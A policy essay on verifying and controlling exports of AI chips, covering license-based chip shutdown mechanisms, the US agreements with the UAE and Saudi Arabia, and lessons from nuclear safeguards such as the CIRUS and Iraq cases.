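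A draft rule from March 2026 would have gone further. RANE's *White House Weighs Regulations Restricting AI Chip Shipments Abroad* (2026) describes possible US site visits for larger orders. For deployments of several hundred thousand chips or more, the host government would have had to make security promises and invest in American AI, so an order for 10,000 chips would not have triggered those requirements. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

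### Chips that stop without a new license

A sending state can keep some control over chips it has sold if they need a license to keep working. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a license as a temporary password that unlocks a fixed amount of computation. Researchers call this offline licensing, because the owner can carry the password to the chip on a storage device. It works as follows:

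1. The chip counts the operations it performs.
2. Before it reaches its limit, the owner asks the license provider for a renewal.
3. The provider checks whether the owner has met the agreed conditions, such as passing an inspection.
4. The provider signs a license that works only on that chip.
5. The chip checks the signature and resets its counter. Without a valid license it shuts down or slows down.

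An H100 performs at most about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 30 days, at 989 trillion per second. If each chip's license covers that many operations, 10,000 chips can perform 2.6 × 10²⁵ before all their licenses need renewal. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the abandoned US control on model weights, would take about four rounds of licenses, however slowly the owner ran the chips. The provider could ask what the owner was doing at each of the three renewals before the training finished.

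A smuggler who stole a chip could use only the computation left on its current license. But an idle chip uses up none of that computation, so the smuggler could store it for a year and then run it at full speed for up to 30 days.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a version that a manufacturer could add to existing chips through a firmware update, possibly within a year. The chips would need to verify new firmware, block older versions, and store the counter securely. An attacker with expensive equipment might defeat these protections, but would struggle to do so reliably on thousands of chips. The provider's signing key is a more attractive target, because anyone who stole it could license every chip.

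A control that stops a smuggler from using a chip can also stop its rightful owner. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as an advantage because governments could pause hardware already in operation. But a receiving state would see that a trade dispute could shut down its hospitals' computers within a month. Licenses that cover a year's work would give it time to find another supplier, but would also let a smuggler use each stolen chip for up to a year.

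The two states could share control of the licenses with a neutral body. Each of the three would hold a key, and a license would need signatures from any two. This would prevent the sender from cutting off the chips alone and the receiver from renewing the licenses alone. When the two states disagreed, the neutral body would decide, so choosing it would become one of the hardest parts of the negotiation. The receiver could also deposit a few months of signed licenses with that body for emergencies.

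### The agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The largest recent American deals mix sales with data centers that American firms run. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares four of them using public sources. G42 is an AI company based in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Humain belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

| Deal | Who runs the chips | Who owns the site | Oversight known by October 2025 |
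|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | Microsoft | G42 | Export license, agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | American firms, including OpenAI and Oracle (expected) | G42 | General framework between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Amazon | Not disclosed | Ordinary export controls |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain (expected) | Ordinary export controls |

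The Microsoft deal has the most detailed known terms. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and they signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite its name, the agreement is between the two companies, although both governments had a say in it. A joint committee should meet every quarter to review compliance. Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, which keeps disputes out of Emirati courts. The agreement appears to cover only the systems Microsoft operates, so G42 could run other chips outside its terms.

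This arrangement makes Microsoft, which knows the technology and has staff on site, responsible for enforcement. But Microsoft also owns part of G42 and has a seat on its board, so exposing a serious violation would damage its own investment. The US government would be wise to seek its own access to the committee's evidence.

The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that US officials first considered approving about 100,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, then raised the number to as many as 500,000. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies would run most of the rest. Some officials thought the May 2025 accord lacked sufficiently detailed security conditions. Chavez reports that the licenses were expected to ban Chinese technology and personnel and to require activity logs, audits and US inspection rights.

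The official approvals for the Gulf companies were smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the statement does not describe, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was to monitor compliance. American operators had earlier received approvals for projects in the UAE. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company had to satisfy "very strict conditions", according to Gulf News' *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*.

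In July 2026 the United States removed the license requirement for many buyers in the UAE. Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who can now receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- Emirati government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries
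- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until April 6, 2027.

The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. It also does not require inspections or regular reports for license-free deliveries, although separate agreements may. When an exporter applies for a license, officials learn in advance who will use the chips and can attach conditions. Without an application, they depend more on export records and on the single BIS export control officer's post in the country. The exporter must still make sure that every end user is on the approved list, and a contractor working inside an approved ministry may not be on it.

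The expiry date on G42 and Core42's status preserves some leverage, because they must apply to keep that status if they have not become US companies by then. Becoming US companies would put them more firmly under US law, but their data centers would still be in the Emirates, where the local government controls access.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same treatment under this rule. Humain had given US officials detailed guarantees before its approval, including a promise not to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). This promise is harder to check than the location of the American chips, because an inspector has to look for Huawei equipment everywhere Humain operates. In October 2026, Humain expanded its business with Nvidia by 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed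 US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

### What is public about compliance in the Gulf

Most of the public evidence comes from the parties themselves. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* confirms that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had arrived by May 2026, but does not say how many. Neither government appears to have published an inventory, an audit result or the full security requirements.

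One of the two main parts of the Emirati safeguards is a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and cybersecurity rules for approved organizations. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* lists regular audits among the environment's requirements. The US State Department described this environment as already operational in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

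The other part is a "common operating picture", which would let American officials watch the use of G42's chips in real time. The UAE Embassy says the system tracks every workload cryptographically and checks that only authorized users have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told a House committee in February 2026 that the system could give American policymakers "total transparency". *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) quotes Helberg as calling it a voluntary pilot.

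If it works as described, the system would show who uses the chips and for what, which is much more than a location check shows. But G42 runs the machines that produce the data, so American officials would need to know that the records come from genuine chips, that no cluster is missing, and that the named users are the real ones. Because the program is voluntary, G42 could presumably leave it without breaking an export rule. The embassy still described the system as a pilot after the license-free rule took effect, so the United States relaxed its controls before the new safeguard had a public track record.

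Outsiders have seen a little of the physical security. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tour of a G42 data center. Company representatives told the visitors that its controls matched typical American commercial standards, and the visitors found no evidence to the contrary, which is mildly reassuring about that building. CSIS also questions whether commercial security in either country will be enough against state-sponsored attackers.

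### American packages and Chinese offers

Through the American AI Exports Program, the United States wants to sell other countries complete AI systems, which groups of companies offer as packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. Selected groups can get faster export-license reviews, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), and the program excludes Chinese companies and technology. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications by July 2026.

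A complete package gives the sending state several independent sources of evidence. The chipmaker can check locations, the cloud operator knows how much computing each customer uses, and the model's developer can look for suspicious questions. If a customer reports that its chips are idle while the model's developer records heavy use, one of the records is wrong. However, the package also makes the receiving state more dependent, since replacing one American component may disrupt the others.

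The Commerce Department would both promote these packages and police them, because one part of the department helps companies sell abroad and another, BIS, enforces the export controls. A faster review could be just as careful if BIS had more staff, but otherwise officials would probably save time by asking fewer questions about the buyer.

China's offers to developing countries have relied more on open models, training and diplomacy. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping developing countries build AI skills. That September, China presented at the UN a capacity-building plan that included ten workshops and training programs by the end of 2025. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have also published the weights of many models, which any country can run without asking China.

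China's offers require little verification that the models are protected, because China has already let everyone copy them. The receiving state still has to check whether the training is useful and whether the models behave as promised. It also needs chips, and China has fewer advanced ones to offer. A government that mainly wants to avoid inspection may prefer the Chinese offer, while one that wants to run large services may accept American conditions to get enough hardware.

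Combining the two can be difficult because American terms can restrict equipment from other countries. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could violate US export controls. Days later a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project with 3,000 Huawei AI servers, and her office soon withdrew the statement.

### What nuclear suppliers demand

Nuclear suppliers have written contracts for this kind of problem since the 1950s. The UAE Embassy cites the country's 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States as evidence that it protects sensitive technology. In that agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, the two main routes to material for a bomb.

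Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets the terms for US nuclear cooperation agreements. A partner without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, including material from other suppliers. It needs American consent to pass what it receives to anyone else. If it explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, the United States can demand the return of the transferred material and equipment, along with certain materials the partner produced with them.

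AI deals already have something like the consent rule, because US law restricts re-exports. A right of return would be new. Returning chips would be physically easier than returning nuclear fuel, which needs heavy shielding after use. Ten thousand chips fit into 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes, which two large cargo planes could carry. The difficulty would be getting the owner to hand them over.

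Material accounting is the basis of nuclear inspections. Suppose a plant begins the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150. It should have 1,050 left. If inspectors measure 1,042, 8 kilograms are missing, the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb. But with a measurement error of 1%, or about 10 kilograms, they can't tell whether anyone took it.

Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them exactly. A company that starts with 10,000, buys 500 and scraps 45 should have 10,455, and any shortfall needs an explanation.

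The IAEA also matches the timing of its inspections to how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, and of low-enriched uranium within about a year. A chip agreement could use the same method. About 758 H100s would take five months to do the computing that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, so a check every five months could reveal the loss of that many chips before such a training run ended. If 3,000 chips disappeared, the sender would have to notice within about five weeks.

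### What India and Iraq exposed

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water to operate it. India promised to use them only for peaceful purposes but did not accept international inspections of the reactor. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion.

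More inspections might have given an earlier warning, but the more basic weakness was that the contract did not explicitly rule out an explosion that India could describe as peaceful. Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had warned India in 1971 that Canada would regard any such test as a breach, but India had not accepted that interpretation. Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India after the test, but it did not get the reactor back, and India kept running it until 2010.

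The main suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common export conditions, because a single supplier has little leverage if the buyer can go to a competitor. The United States also tightened its own law in 1978.

An AI agreement limited to "civilian use" could fail the way the Indian one did. The parties would have to decide in advance whether a ministry of defense may use the chips for payroll, medical care or network security. The July 2026 rule for the UAE avoids this problem for government buyers by approving the armed forces as recipients.

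Iraq exposed two other weaknesses. It did part of its secret weapons work at the Tuwaitha research center, where inspectors regularly checked its declared nuclear material. The inspectors also had little practical ability to look beyond the declared locations. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash program to make a bomb from safeguarded highly enriched uranium, which foreign suppliers had provided as fuel for research reactors. Iraq hoped to finish before inspectors could stop it, but the 1991 war interrupted the work. Until then, every kilogram could have been in its proper place, since an accurate inventory shows only that a state has not yet taken the material, not whether it will take it later.

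The secret buildings matter less if the state sending AI chips wants only to protect its own shipment, because it knows what it sent. If it wants to limit the receiving state's total AI capability, it has to find any secret buildings, as the inspectors in Iraq had to. The crash program is a concern in either case, because the receiving government can redirect all 10,000 chips to a forbidden task in an afternoon.

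### Whether civilian nuclear help spreads weapons

Political scientists disagree about the overall effect of nuclear assistance. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analyzed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving help were more likely to start weapons programs and to acquire the bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He argues that civilian help provides skills and materials that make a weapons program cheaper and more likely to succeed.

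Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that states receiving IAEA technical assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes producing and reprocessing fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result is striking because the IAEA also inspects civilian nuclear programs to prevent their military use.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) is more reassuring. Miller accepts that nuclear energy gives a country technical ability, but argues that it also makes a secret weapons program easier to detect and sanctions more expensive. Taiwan, for example, depended on the United States for protection and reactor fuel, and in 1988 American pressure forced it to close a research reactor connected with its secret weapons work.

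Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that assistance can also promote nonproliferation directly. Suppliers have used it to persuade states to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept inspections. A study that counts only the technology a state received would leave out the commitments it made in return.

Researchers disagree partly because they study different things. A signed cooperation agreement may never lead to a reactor, and a country with nuclear power stations may have no enrichment plant. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian nuclear help. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so a few unusual cases can change a statistical result.

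The findings are largely compatible. Assistance can make a weapon easier to build while giving the supplier more influence over whether the recipient builds one. Which effect is stronger should depend on what the supplier provides and how long the recipient needs it. For AI, this favors renewable access and regular chip deliveries over a single transfer of weights or skills. But a recipient that learns to manage without the supplier keeps the ability it gained after the supplier loses its influence.

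### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear accounting has useful lessons for verifying where chips are, but few for model weights and remote customers, because plutonium can't be copied and reactors can't be used over the internet.

Low-enriched uranium also needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, which gives inspectors time to notice. A chip can analyze medical images and help design a weapon on the same day, without any conversion. Two governments may also argue for years about whether a model for finding software flaws is defensive, whereas most people can agree on whether a nuclear explosion has happened.

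Secret nuclear work often leaves physical traces. IAEA inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories can find microscopic particles that show whether someone has enriched uranium there. A computation leaves no such residue, so unless someone recorded it at the time, an inspector who arrives a month later may find no trace of it on the servers and only a bill for the electricity used.

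Verification of AI transfers also has a weaker legal basis than nuclear verification. Nearly every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have given the IAEA a right to inspect. AI has no equivalent treaty or inspectorate, so each sending state must negotiate its own access, often through private companies.

An AI supplier has some advantages over a nuclear supplier. A chip can sign a statement of its identity and can be made to run only with a license, neither of which is possible with a fuel rod. Chips also need replacing much sooner. A nuclear supplier may have to watch a reactor for 40 years or more, as Canada's experience with CIRUS suggests, while a buyer of AI chips will probably want new ones within five. The sending state can therefore make the next shipment depend on how the buyer handled the last one, as long as no other supplier offers comparable chips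 on easier terms.
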